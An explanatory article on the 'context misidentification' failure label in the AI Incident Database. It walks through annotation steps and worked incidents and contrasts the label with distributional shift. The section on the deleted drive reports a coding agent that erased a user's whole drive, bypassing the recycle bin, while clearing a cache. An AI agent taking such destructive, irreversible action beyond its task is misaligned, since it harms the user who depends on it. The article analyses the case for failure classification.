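# Context misidentification as a failure label in the AI Incident Database

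## What the label means and where it comes from

Context misidentification is a label for one technical cause of failure in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems. It marks incidents in which a system misidentified the situation it was operating in, such as a street scene or what a user wanted. The label belongs to the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which has three linked sets of labels for what a system was for, how engineers built it and why it failed.

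### The database and its evidence

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026, as its executive director, Sean McGregor, wrote in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). A report is a news article or other document, and an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. For example, *Incident 30*, on the poor performance of robots in Tesla's factories, has 28 reports. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it.

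The editors define an incident as any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives self-driving Uber cars running red lights as an example of near-harm. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry records that somebody has connected an AI system with a harm, and doesn't require a technical investigation.

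Annotators have to infer causes because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) begins by comparing AI with aviation, where operators must report incidents and the reports include analytical findings. AI had no such mandate at the time, so analysts worked from "open source" incidents, meaning publicly known ones. Outsiders nearly always know what the system was for, and in many cases they can find out how it worked, but they have to rely on expert judgment to say why it failed. Context misidentification is a claim about why a system failed, which is the least observable of the three.

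Part of the difficulty is that companies don't disclose the relevant facts. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, add that some facts can't be recovered at all, for example when a device didn't log its inputs or somebody destroyed the logs. Causation raises the same problem, because saying that a system caused a harm means saying what would have happened without it. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities, but Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even with mandatory reporting.

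News coverage sometimes has enough detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of what people can learn from the AIID, mentions one incident whose public record supported a thorough analysis, but says that most incidents in the database lack reports of that quality. The missing detail is often what is needed to judge context. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how a taxonomy might file two vehicle collisions under the same harm and the same technical cause, and so lose the differences in what triggered each collision and where the system's processing failed.

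### The GMF taxonomy

Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed GMF for documents of this kind. They released their paper in November 2022 and presented it at the SafeAI workshop in February 2023. Its three sets of labels are:

- AI System Goals: what the operator deployed the system to do, for example face recognition.
- AI Methods and Technologies: how engineers built it, for example with a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models.
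- AI Failure Causes: technical reasons for the harm, for example concept drift, in which the relation between a system's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time.

On the database's website, the field for failure causes is called "AI Technical Failure", and context misidentification is one of the values an annotator can enter. An annotator who knows the AI system's goal can look up earlier incidents with the same goal, use them to judge which methods are likely, and then use the goal and methods to judge the cause.

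The tags in each set form a flat list, with no narrower failure causes grouped under broader ones. "Limited Dataset", another GMF failure cause, describes a condition that existed before the system went wrong, while context misidentification describes the mistake the system made at the time. A limited dataset could well cause a system to misread context, so both labels can apply to one incident, but the list doesn't show that one might explain the other. Annotators do combine labels, and incidents in the trial batch that Pittaras and McGregor describe had an average of 3.78 failure causes.

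Pittaras and McGregor also left the lists of goals, methods and failures open, so that the tags could develop along with opinion among AI safety researchers. Their paper gives a few failure causes as examples, and context misidentification is not one of them. This omission does not count against the label, because an annotator could have added it later, but readers cannot determine the label's meaning from the founding paper.

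Every GMF label carries one of two confidence levels. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure "almost certainly contributes" to the failure in the incident, and a potential one "probably contributes" to it. The word "known" is misleading because it refers to the annotator's confidence, and an annotator can be nearly certain about a cause that no engineer has confirmed. Neither level has a published numerical threshold. There is also no level for a cause that is merely possible, so an annotator who thinks a misreading of context is possible but unlikely can record that only in a comment on another label.

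Annotators often use both levels, known and potential. In the trial batch of 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were potential. About a sixth of the labels were goals, and if nearly all of those were known, as the paper's remarks on goals suggest, then the potential share among methods and failure causes was closer to 60%. Paeth and colleagues say that experts and editors can raise or lower a label's level on review, helped by the passages of report text (snippets) and the comments that annotators attach as evidence.

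GMF covers only technical failings, but the database also includes harms from AI systems that work as their makers intended, such as a convincing deepfake. Paeth and colleagues conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. An incident can therefore lack the context misidentification label because the system identified its context correctly, because nobody could tell whether it had, because GMF did not fit the case, or because no annotator got to it.

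*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes in a comparison of incident collections that GMF labels are optional. In 2024, about a quarter of the database's incidents had them. The taxonomy was still in use in September 2026, when the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* showed three as applied: GMF, the AI Harm Taxonomy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the taxonomies of the MIT AI Risk Repository. CSET's taxonomy characterizes harms for people who work on public policy. MIT's sorts risks by domain and by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. For the factory robots of Incident 30, the MIT subdomain is "Lack of capability or robustness", which would fit a misread scene, a worn sensor and many other problems. A machine assigned the MIT labels on the incident's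 page, while GMF is designed to rely on human experts who give their reasons.

### A working definition

Pittaras and McGregor planned to give each label a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words, which would tell annotators exactly what the label means. Neither their paper nor the database's GMF page includes a description for context misidentification. The page defines the field "AI Technical Failure" and lists its five most frequent values at each confidence level, but this label is not among them. If a description exists, it is probably in the database's downloadable data, the taxonomy's source files or the annotators' interface.

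The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for definitions "clear enough to resolve classification disputes" and strongly encourages guidance or examples. The policy governs the admission of new taxonomies, so GMF, which was already in place, did not have to meet it. But annotators who disagreed about context misidentification would have no public text to settle the dispute.

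The following definition is unofficial. It combines the plain sense of the label's name with GMF's general definition of a technical failure, and any official wording should replace it:

> The system took the situation it was operating in for a different one, and that mistake contributed to the harm or near-harm.

The claim that a system "took" one situation for another needs defending, because it may suggest that the system represented its situation internally and got it wrong. Many systems have no such representation. A face matcher compares faces, and it may have no component that checks where a face is or what it is printed on. On a strict reading, such a system cannot misidentify its context because it never identifies one, and the fault lies with the engineers who left out the check.

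Under the strict reading, annotators could almost never apply the label, because news reports describe what a system did and hardly ever what it represented internally. The working definition therefore requires only behavioral evidence. A system took context A for context B if its output was inappropriate in A but would have been appropriate in B. This broader label covers both systems that misjudged their surroundings and systems that never examined them. The two faults need different repairs, and an engineer can't tell from the label alone which repair to make.

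### What a system can misread

"Context" covers at least four kinds of thing. The examples below illustrate each kind, but annotators may not have given the label to the incidents among them.

The most familiar kind of context is the physical scene. A vehicle has to recognize what sort of place it is in and what is happening there, as well as the individual objects around it. In Incident 434, a Tesla allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pileup. The car misread the scene if it detected the walls and traffic correctly but treated the tunnel as a blocked road. Detecting an obstacle that was not there would be a different mistake. Paeth and colleagues cite the case and note that reports on such accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell one kind of mistake from another.

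A system can also misread whether an object is real or is a picture, a reflection or a toy. In the clearest case, a Chinese traffic camera system shamed a businesswoman for jaywalking after capturing her portrait in an advertisement (Tech in Asia, *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus*, 2018).

With text, the context is who wrote the words, to whom, and in what spirit. Suppose a moderation system removes a newspaper's post that quotes a threat against a politician. Even if the system parsed every word correctly, it mistook the quotation for the newspaper's own speech.

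The last kind is the user's intent. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to "clean up" a folder, hoping to have the files sorted, and the assistant deletes half of them. Deleting files is one ordinary sense of "clean up", but not the one the user meant. Intent is probably the hardest of the four to establish from a news report, because users usually explain what they wanted only after the harm. This kind of failure also borders on misuse. A chatbot that complies with a request because of an attacker's cover story has clearly misread the attacker's intent, yet McGregor would call the event a security incident if the model was not supposed to serve the request.

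All four differ from misreading the object itself. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the mistake would disappear if the system had identified the object correctly and everything else had stayed the same. In Incident 145, Tesla's Autopilot took the moon for a yellow traffic light. Identifying the moon correctly would have removed the mistake, so this was an error about an object. In the jaywalking case, the system was still mistaken even though it had matched the face to the right woman.

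The test is less decisive than it looks, because context often prevents errors about objects. A human driver might also briefly mistake a yellow disc for a traffic light, but would drop the idea on noticing that the disc hung far above an empty road. Autopilot arguably failed to use the scene in this way, which would qualify the moon incident for the context label. But some surrounding clue could have corrected almost any recognition error, so by this standard the label would apply to nearly every failure of computer vision. It seems better to keep it for cases where the evidence points to a mistake about the situation beyond misidentifying an object.

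Incident 72, the worked example in Pittaras and McGregor's paper, shows how similar the two can be. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, with a picture of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them", and police arrested him, as Quartz reported in *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017). According to a second news report in the AI Incident Database, the Arabic greeting and the Hebrew for "attack them" differ by a single letter. By the test above, the software misread the words, because a correct translation would have removed the problem.

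The police also misread the context. They saw a threat in the photo because attackers had used bulldozers before, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. GMF's failure causes describe technical faults in the AI system, so the officers' mistake does not justify the label. To apply it, an annotator would have to argue that the translation software should have taken into account the photo, or how unlikely it was that a man would announce an attack beside a picture of himself at work. Neither of the two news reports indicates that the software took the photo into account.

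## Assigning the label to an incident

In Pittaras and McGregor's GMF procedure, an annotator labels the system's goal, looks up past incidents with the same goal, and infers the methods. The annotator then searches again by method before inferring the failure causes. Each label is backed with snippets, a confidence level and a written rationale.

Pittaras and McGregor write the inference about methods as M | I, G, M<sub>H</sub>, T, meaning the likely methods M given the incident's reports I, the goal G, the methods in similar past incidents M<sub>H</sub>, and technical knowledge T. To infer failure causes, the annotator also uses the methods just inferred and the failure causes of those past incidents. The notation comes from conditional probability, but the annotator relies on judgment and calculates nothing.

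Incident 36, the jaywalking case, shows where signs of a misread context can appear. In November 2018, a street screen in the Chinese city of Ningbo that displays people caught jaywalking showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree. Li reported in the South China Morning Post that surveillance cameras had captured her image from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. Tang (2018) reported in Caixin that the police acknowledged the mistake on the social network Weibo and said they had upgraded the system.

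### The goal and similar incidents

For Incident 36 an annotator chose "Face Recognition" as the goal and marked it as known.

At this step it helps to write down what the goal assumes about the situation. A jaywalking camera, for example, works only if the faces it captures belong to people on foot. If the reports show that such an assumption was false, context misidentification is a candidate label. This kind of failure can be hard to see from the goal label alone. The Ningbo system recognized the right face, so it achieved "Face Recognition" in the narrow sense, but it failed to do what the police wanted, which was to catch pedestrians crossing illegally.

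The annotator then retrieves past incidents with the same goal. The AI Incident Database lists 24 incidents with face recognition as a known goal, but incidents with the same goal can have different causes. If police arrest someone because a system matched a suspect's photo to the wrong person, the mistake concerns identity. Cases in which a system mistook a photograph, a mask or a screen for a person are more useful precedents for Ningbo. To find them, annotators should read the snippets and comments as well as the failure labels, because a remark about context may be in another field.

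### The methods

News reports on Ningbo give a rough outline of the system. According to a Mashable article in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 36*, technology of this kind recognizes an offender's face, checks it against a database and posts the person's information. An annotator can infer from this that the system has at least two components, one that finds faces in an image and one that compares them with stored faces.

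For context misidentification, a missing component can matter as much as those present. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* questions the system's liveness detection, its ability to tell a living person in front of the camera from a picture. The Ningbo system may have lacked this check, or the check may have failed. The working definition covers both possibilities, so the annotator can consider the label without knowing which is true.

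Searching by method can find incidents that a search by goal would miss. Face detection is a known technology in 36 incidents, while face recognition is a known goal in 24. For example, a system that counts shoppers has a different goal from a jaywalking camera, but it could also mistake a poster for a person.

Annotators also have to describe the version of the system that failed. Paeth and colleagues point out that a later version of a model can change which methods and failure causes apply, while the goal is less likely to change. The Ningbo police upgraded their system within days at most and gave little detail about the change. Another report on the incident's page, from Engadget, quotes the police's aim to "reduce the false recognition rate" and adds that it's unclear how they could have addressed this particular problem. If the police had announced that they added a liveness check,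 that would have been good evidence that the old system lacked one. A lower false recognition rate sounds more like a remedy for matching the wrong person, which is not what happened to Dong.

### The failure causes

Under the working definition, an annotator has to name both the situation the system was in and the situation in which its output would have been right. In Ningbo, the system was processing an image of an advertisement on a bus, but its output would have been right for a pedestrian crossing against the light.

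The reports must also give some reason to think that the system treated the first situation as the second. Naming two situations isn't enough, because almost any wrong output would be right in some other situation. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 would be right if the user had typed 2 + 3, but nobody would say that it misread its context. In the Ningbo incident the reason is strong, because the system put Dong on a screen reserved for jaywalkers.

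Other causes may apply alongside this one. "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" is among the most common potential failure causes in the database. Judging by its name, it covers systems whose data lack an attribute they need. If the cameras didn't record depth, that could explain why the system couldn't tell a poster from a person. No report confirms this, so the annotator could mark the cause only as potential.

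### Snippets, confidence and rationale

Words such as "confused" and "misinterpreted" make weak snippets for context misidentification. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 253* contains a 2022 tweet saying that three driverless cars from the company Cruise "got confused and stopped" in San Francisco. The tweet suggests that the cars misunderstood the street, but a bystander usually can't see why a car has stopped. These cars had allegedly lost their connection to Cruise's server, and the annotator listed a software bug, a hardware failure and a backup failure as potential causes.

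Statements from the operator deserve more weight, especially when they are embarrassing. For Ningbo the best snippet is the police's own account of where the image came from. It also supports a high confidence level. The annotator can be nearly certain that the system treated an advertisement as a pedestrian, even without knowing which component was at fault. A complete annotation might look like this:

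The label "context misidentification" applies as a known failure cause to an incident in which a system matched a face to the right woman but treated her picture as a pedestrian. The supporting snippet is "an advertisement featuring her face on the side of a bus, local police said". The system's output would have been correct if she had been crossing the road. The reports do not establish whether it had a liveness check, so the label describes the mistake and not the faulty component.

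The rationale matters most when the annotator has had to infer a lot. Pittaras and McGregor want it to show other annotators and editors how the annotator reached the decision. In their trial, annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes if the annotator had to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes if suitable labels already existed. Incident 36 has 24 reports, too many to read closely in five minutes, so an annotator in a hurry would probably rely on the headlines, which are the least careful part of most news reports.

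### What the database records about Ningbo

The sample annotation above is an illustration. The actual annotator attached a headline about the traffic camera mistaking a bus ad for a human, and commented that "the context of ‘not a living human’ was not detected". The annotator attributed the problem to the system's face detection, which should have returned a negative result.

This comment is nearly a definition of context misidentification, but the annotator filed it under the system's goal. The comment describes something that went wrong, so it doesn't seem to explain the choice of "Face Recognition" as the goal. Perhaps the annotator used the first comment field on the form for remarks about the whole incident.

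The page for Incident 36 displays no failure causes, so it can't settle whether anyone assigned the label. A failure label can exist without a failure snippet. For the chess case discussed below, a staging copy of the database lists a failure cause, although the live page has no snippet for it. Confirming that Incident 36 carries the context misidentification label requires checking the full record, for example in the database's downloadable data. Until then, a writer can accurately say only that an annotator described a failure to detect context.

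### Incident 72 and the mistranslated greeting

Pittaras and McGregor applied the same steps to Incident 72, in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and arrived at different causes. They labeled the goal "Translation". They then searched for similar incidents and found one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and another in which a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

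They based the method labels on an unusually informative report, which mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation and named the kinds of neural network involved. They chose "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which here means using the patterns in which words occur to learn how to translate them. They assigned "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data" as the failure causes.

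The example leaves out the annotators' comments, so their reasons have to be inferred. Limited training data has direct support in a snippet, which says that Arabic's many dialects make it particularly difficult for translation software and cause regular mistakes. A system trained on few examples of a dialect's greeting may translate it as something more common that looks similar. Distributional bias would then describe the system's tendency to favor words and uses that are more common in its training data.

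The case for distributional bias seems to rest more on the retrieved incidents. Both involve prejudice against a group of people, and a translation that turns an Arab man's greeting into a threat resembles them in the harm it does. The software might have made the same kind of error with a word unrelated to violence, and nobody would have reported it. Retrieved incidents can therefore suggest a cause without providing any evidence that it produced the error.

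An annotator might also be able to defend context misidentification. Apart from the argument that the software should have considered the photo, the best argument for the label is that a writer's dialect of Arabic is part of the context. If the software mistook one dialect for another, it might have read every letter correctly and still produced the wrong meaning.

This argument works only if the greeting means something like "attack them" in some other variety of Arabic. The available evidence suggests instead that the software misread a word. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* reports Arabic speakers saying that Facebook's transliteration of the word "is not an actual word in Arabic", although it could look like the verb "to hurt". The linguistics blog Language Log's *“Good morning” considered dangerous* calls the description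 of the mistake "puzzling", so the linguistic details are uncertain. An annotator could at most mark context misidentification as potential, and it seems better to leave the label off unless evidence emerges that the software misjudged the dialect.

### Driving scenes

The Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light is a weak example of context misidentification, because the car misidentified an object. The AI Incident Database's page for the case, *Incident 145*, lists GMF among the applied taxonomies but displays no GMF labels, so it doesn't show whether an annotator disagreed.

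Similar incidents also suggest that the system confused traffic signals with things that looked like them. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 97*, a Tesla mistook flags with "COOP" written on them in red letters for traffic lights. Business Insider's report on the moon incident mentions owners whose cars misidentified billboards and Burger King signs.

There is also little evidence of any effect on the car. The owner's video focuses on the car's center screen, and he wrote that the car kept wanting to slow down. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* reports that someone asked him whether he could feel the car slowing down, because the speed on the screen does not appear to change.

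A better example is a Tesla that mistook traffic lights carried on a truck for a series of lights installed along the road. The car correctly identified the objects as traffic lights but failed to recognize that they were cargo and controlled no traffic. The label fits well under the working definition, but that is this report's judgment. A staging copy of the record in the AI Incident Database has only the MIT taxonomy's labels and no GMF annotation.

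A more recent case is harder to decide. In 2026 a robotaxi from Amazon's company Zoox drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene in Las Vegas, as Autoweek reported in an article collected by the AI Incident Database. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its robotaxis. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Zoox Recalls Self-Driving Cars After Smoke Detection Failure at Emergency Scene* (2026), the car failed to detect heavy smoke and got in the way of first responders, and the update improves smoke detection. (The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs its own monitor of AI incidents.)

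The immediate fault was one of perception if the car did not detect the smoke, but a misreading of the scene if it detected the smoke and drove on as though the road were open. The remedy chosen suggests a fault of perception. But the car also treated an emergency as ordinary traffic, and a scene with firefighters at work presumably offers clues other than smoke. Based on the news coverage alone, context misidentification is a reasonable potential cause. This too is a judgment about the case, not a label taken from the database.

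### The chess videos

In June 2020 the chess YouTuber Antonio Radić was interviewing the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura live when the broadcast cut out. *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (Knight, 2021) reports that YouTube told viewers it had removed the video for "harmful and dangerous" content, and that the video stayed offline for 24 hours. The likely explanation is that software for detecting hate speech reacted to chess terms such as "black", "white" and "attack".

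The database assigns a different failure cause here. A staging copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 144* lists "Hate Speech Detection" as the goal and "Distributional Bias" as the only failure cause, marked as known. An annotator presumably reasoned that the software had learned from text in which these words often appear in racist remarks.

Context misidentification fits at least as well. The software could have recognized every word correctly and still been wrong, because the words were harmless in a conversation about chess. Removal would have been appropriate if Radić had used the same words to threaten people. Both labels can apply, since skewed training data could explain why the software misread the conversation.

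The confidence level should be "potential", because YouTube's reason for the removal is unconfirmed. In one snippet on the live page in the AI Incident Database, YouTube's AI only "might have misinterpreted" the conversation. The other snippet comes from a study by computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, who ran software on more than 680,000 comments from five chess channels. In a sample of the flagged comments, 82% contained no obvious racist language or hate speech. This result makes misinterpretation a more plausible explanation, but the study covered written comments, not Radić's video. As in the Ningbo case, the annotator attached this evidence to the system's goal, although it concerns the failure.

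### The deleted drive

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, raise the question of intent. In late 2025 a photographer in Greece, whom reports call Tassos M, asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a tool to sort his images by rating (PiunikaWeb, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent was trying to clear the project's cache of temporary files when it ran a command that deleted everything on his D: drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and he said attempts to recover the files had largely failed.

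The database probably has no GMF labels for this incident. Its counts for the most common GMF labels were the same in November 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that annotators added few or no labels between those dates.

Whether context misidentification fits depends on what the agent got wrong. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* describes the error as a misinterpreted command to clear the cache. If the agent interpreted the command as a request to empty the whole drive, it misread the user's intent and the label applies. But it may have interpreted the request correctly and put the wrong location into the delete command, which would be closer to a typing error.

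The command would have been right for a user who wanted to erase the drive, so the case fits the literal wording of the working definition. But there is no sign that the agent took Tassos M for such a user. TechRadar's "misinterpreted" is a journalist's description of the outcome, like the tweet about the confused Cruise cars. An annotator could settle the question with the agent's log. A plan to empty the drive would support the label, while a plan to clear one folder, followed by a command aimed at the whole drive, would count against it. An annotator who has only the public reports should leave the label off.

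## Telling context misidentification from distributional shift

The developers of the Ningbo system may have trained it without any pictures of bus advertisements. If so, an engineer could explain the jaywalking mistake as distributional shift, a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. The same incident can also be a context misidentification, because misidentification is a mistake about one input, while shift is a difference between two collections of inputs.

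### The two definitions

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and let c be the situation it came from. Let f(x) be the situation that the system treated x as coming from, judged by its output. The system misidentifies the context of x when

> f(x) ≠ c

Now let P<sub>train</sub>(X, C) be the joint distribution of inputs and contexts in the training data, meaning how often each input occurs together with each context. Let P<sub>use</sub>(X, C) be the same for the system's working life. There is distributional shift when

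> P<sub>train</sub>(X, C) ≠ P<sub>use</sub>(X, C)

The second formula does not contain f. Whether there is shift depends on the data alone, and a system may cope with it perfectly well. Three kinds have names of their own:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but a given input still points to each context with the same probability, so P(X) changes and P(C | X) does not.
- Label shift: some contexts become more or less common, but each looks the way it did before, so P(C) changes and P(X | C) does not.
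- Concept drift: the same input comes to mean something else over time, so P(C | X) changes.

*What is Model Drift?*, a glossary page from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives the example of a fraud detection model from before the pandemic that performs poorly afterward because shopping patterns changed. A customer's first large online grocery order might have been a fair sign of a stolen card in 2019 but an ordinary purchase in April 2020.

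If a context becomes more common, P(C | X) usually changes too, by Bayes' rule, so some label shift would also count as concept drift under these formulas. It seems clearer to keep "concept drift" for cases where the right answer to the same input has changed for some other reason.

Distributional shift often occurs without context misidentification. If the police move a jaywalking camera to a street near a university, it will photograph younger faces, but it may still correctly identify every pedestrian as a pedestrian.

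### A worked example

A hypothetical face check illustrates the reverse case and an effect of shift that is easy to misread. The check accepts 99% of living faces and wrongly accepts 20% of printed ones. The table shows its results for 100,000 faces, first when 0.1% are printed and then when 5% are.

| | 0.1% printed | 5% printed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed faces | 100 | 5,000 |
| Printed faces accepted | 20 | 1,000 |
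| Living faces accepted | 98,901 | 94,050 |
| Printed share of accepted faces | about 0.02% | about 1.05% |

Suppose that 0.1% of the faces in the training data were printed as well, and that the data matched the conditions of use in every other way. At the lower rate there is then no shift, but the check still mistakes 20 printed faces for living people. At the higher rate there is label shift, and the printed share of accepted faces is about 52 times as large, although the check is unchanged and still has a 20% chance of accepting any particular printed face.

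The size of the increase depends on which errors one counts. The check also rejects 1% of living faces, and if one includes those errors, the overall error rate less than doubles, from 1.02% to 1.95%. But a jaywalker whom the camera ignores has no reason to complain, so an incident database would mostly contain the other kind of error, which multiplied.

Shift therefore explains why there are more incidents of this kind, but not why the check accepted a particular printed face. An annotator could establish the misidentification from a single incident, but would need to know how common printed faces were in training and in use to establish the shift, and news reports rarely include that information.

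Shift can also cause misidentification directly. Suppose advertisers replace their posters with bright screens, and the check accepts 60% of the faces on the screens. Many of the new mistakes would not have happened with paper posters, so the change in inputs helped cause them.

### Image recognizers and their backgrounds

Researchers have studied this kind of effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that automatically photograph passing animals. Each camera produces many pictures with nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from twenty cameras. They trained a recognizer on images from some of the locations, then tested it on new images from those locations and on images from locations not used in training. It misclassified 19.06% of the images from the training locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones.

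The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift can't explain much of the gap. More training images per location barely helped, which suggests the data lacked variety more than volume. The gap persisted when the researchers cropped the images to the animal, so reliance on the background is only part of the explanation. Cropping removes most of the scenery but leaves differences in lighting, distance and angle.

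Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar places. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model for recognizing species, at 546 camera traps without training it on any of them. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Larger models don't necessarily rely less on the background. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. One test uses composite pictures, such as a city car in the countryside next to a cow. The researchers scored each model on the combination of car, background and nearby object that it handled worst. This score had a correlation of only 0.05 with model size, compared with 0.41 with the amount of training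 data. One model with 83.0% accuracy on a standard recognition test scored 31.2% on its worst combination, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models have at most 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

For those, the most direct evidence comes from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), which took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture and added questions about different objects in the same pictures. The new questions were about objects that were present but out of place, or absent but expected. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a perfect F1 score of 100 on the original questions and about 61 on the new ones. (F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50 here.) In one picture of an office, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train.

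On the researchers' full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.61, slightly behind the much smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The benchmark may be hard partly because its questions about objects that are present cover only the smaller objects in each picture. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

Most of the errors in these experiments are about objects, so they are not good evidence of context misidentification. A recognizer that calls a coyote a dog because the hillside is new to it has misidentified an animal. In the office picture, GPT-5 may well have identified the context correctly and then relied on it too much, since trains are rare in offices. An annotator who finds that the surroundings misled a system still has to check whether the system misidentified the surroundings.

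### When the input lacks the information

Some mistakes about context would survive any amount of training data of the same kind. Suppose a camera delivers small, flat pictures of faces. Among pictures that look exactly like x, 70% come from living people and 30% from posters. The best possible guess is "living", and it is wrong 30% of the time. In general, a system that has only x to go on cannot have an error rate on x below

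> 1 − max<sub>c</sub> P(c | x)

which is the probability that the likeliest context is not the true one. A million more flat pictures would let developers estimate the 30% more precisely without lowering it. A depth sensor could lower it, and so could a second of video in which the person blinks.

Beery and colleagues note that even biologists need the neighboring frames to identify the animals in hard camera-trap images. *EyeQ* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could name the objects around a person from reflections in the person's cornea. Adding one sentence that named the scene, such as "The user is in a kitchen", cut misclassifications from 293 to 150 and invented objects from 140 to 60. It did not help the models find objects that the reflection did not capture, even obvious ones such as a fork in a kitchen.

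As a rough check, annotators can ask whether a person with only the system's input could have told the two situations apart. In the Ningbo case, the full street image probably showed the side of a bus. But if the system cropped the image to the face before comparing it with stored faces, it may have removed the evidence that the face was on a bus. "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" would then describe the cause better than "Limited Dataset". Context misidentification would apply in either case.

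### Choosing among the failure labels

The taxonomy's page doesn't define the neighboring GMF labels either, so the interpretations in this table are based on the labels' names and ordinary usage in machine learning.

| Label | What it claims | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Context misidentification | The system treated one situation as another | An account of the real situation and of the one the output suited |
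| Generalization failure | The system does worse on cases unlike those it learned from | Success on familiar cases and failure on unfamiliar ones |
| Concept drift | The right answer to the same input has changed since training | A dated change in the world, with good performance before it |
| Distributional bias | The training data overrepresented a pairing, and the system applied it where it was false | Errors that lean toward the common pairing |
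| Limited dataset | The training data had too few relevant examples | A statement about the data, or improvement after developers added examples |

An annotator can tell from the incident itself whether context misidentification applies. The other four labels describe the system's training or its record over many cases, so they need evidence from outside the incident, and annotators will more often mark them "potential" than "known".

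An unusual situation is weak evidence for any of the four. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model for each camera trap on images from all periods at that site, which removed most of the shift over time. This model still did worse than the general one at 214 of the 546 sites, so a system can evidently fail at a site for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

The same study shows why "Limited Dataset" and "Distributional Bias" can be hard to separate. The two most common species made up about 71% of the images at an average site, while the two rarest had about 49 images between them. When the researchers simply retrained the general model on the images collected so far at each of 20 sites, its average accuracy on later images fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A method that corrected for the imbalance and changed fewer of the model's parameters raised accuracy to 82.2%. The data had too few examples of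 some species and too many of others, so an annotator could defend both labels.

Engineers with access to a model can measure a learned association directly. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks a collection of images by a model's score for how well they match a query, then compares how common a feature is among the top images and in the whole collection. For the query "person", smiling people were 12.3 percentage points more common among one model's top-ranked faces than in the collection, and the preference also appeared in a second collection. News reports almost never include such a measurement. The nearest substitute is a series of incidents with errors skewed in the same direction.

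An incident should get more than one label when there is separate evidence for each. For example, a bank's security software might have learned before 2020 that a masked person at the counter means a robbery. If it then raises the alarm over a masked customer during the pandemic, it has misidentified the context because of concept drift. The date and the change in mask-wearing are evidence of the drift, and the false alarm is evidence of the misidentification. The annotator's comment should say that the first led to the second.

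In the Ningbo case, context misidentification is the only label that the evidence supports with high confidence. Generalization failure is a reasonable "potential" label if the annotator thinks the developers trained and tested the system on pedestrians alone, but no report describes the training data. Concept drift doesn't fit, because a face on a bus didn't indicate a pedestrian when the developers trained the system either.

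### The broader CSET and MIT classes

Incident 36 also has two much coarser classifications. CSET's first taxonomy classes it as "Robustness", one of three types of failure. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines this as unsafe operation caused by a feature of the system's surroundings or inputs, or by a change in them. The other two types are "Specification", which means that the system's behavior did not match what its designer or operator really wanted, and "Assurance", which means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

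"Robustness" fits the Ningbo case (Incident 36) with or without distributional shift, because the label covers both features of the environment, such as a portrait on a bus, and changes in it, such as the arrival of a new kind of advertisement. "Specification" is also arguable, because the police wanted to catch pedestrians and the system detected a face. CSET's annotators could evidently choose more than one class, since the counts for this field add up to 118 for about 100 incidents, but they recorded only "Robustness" for this one.

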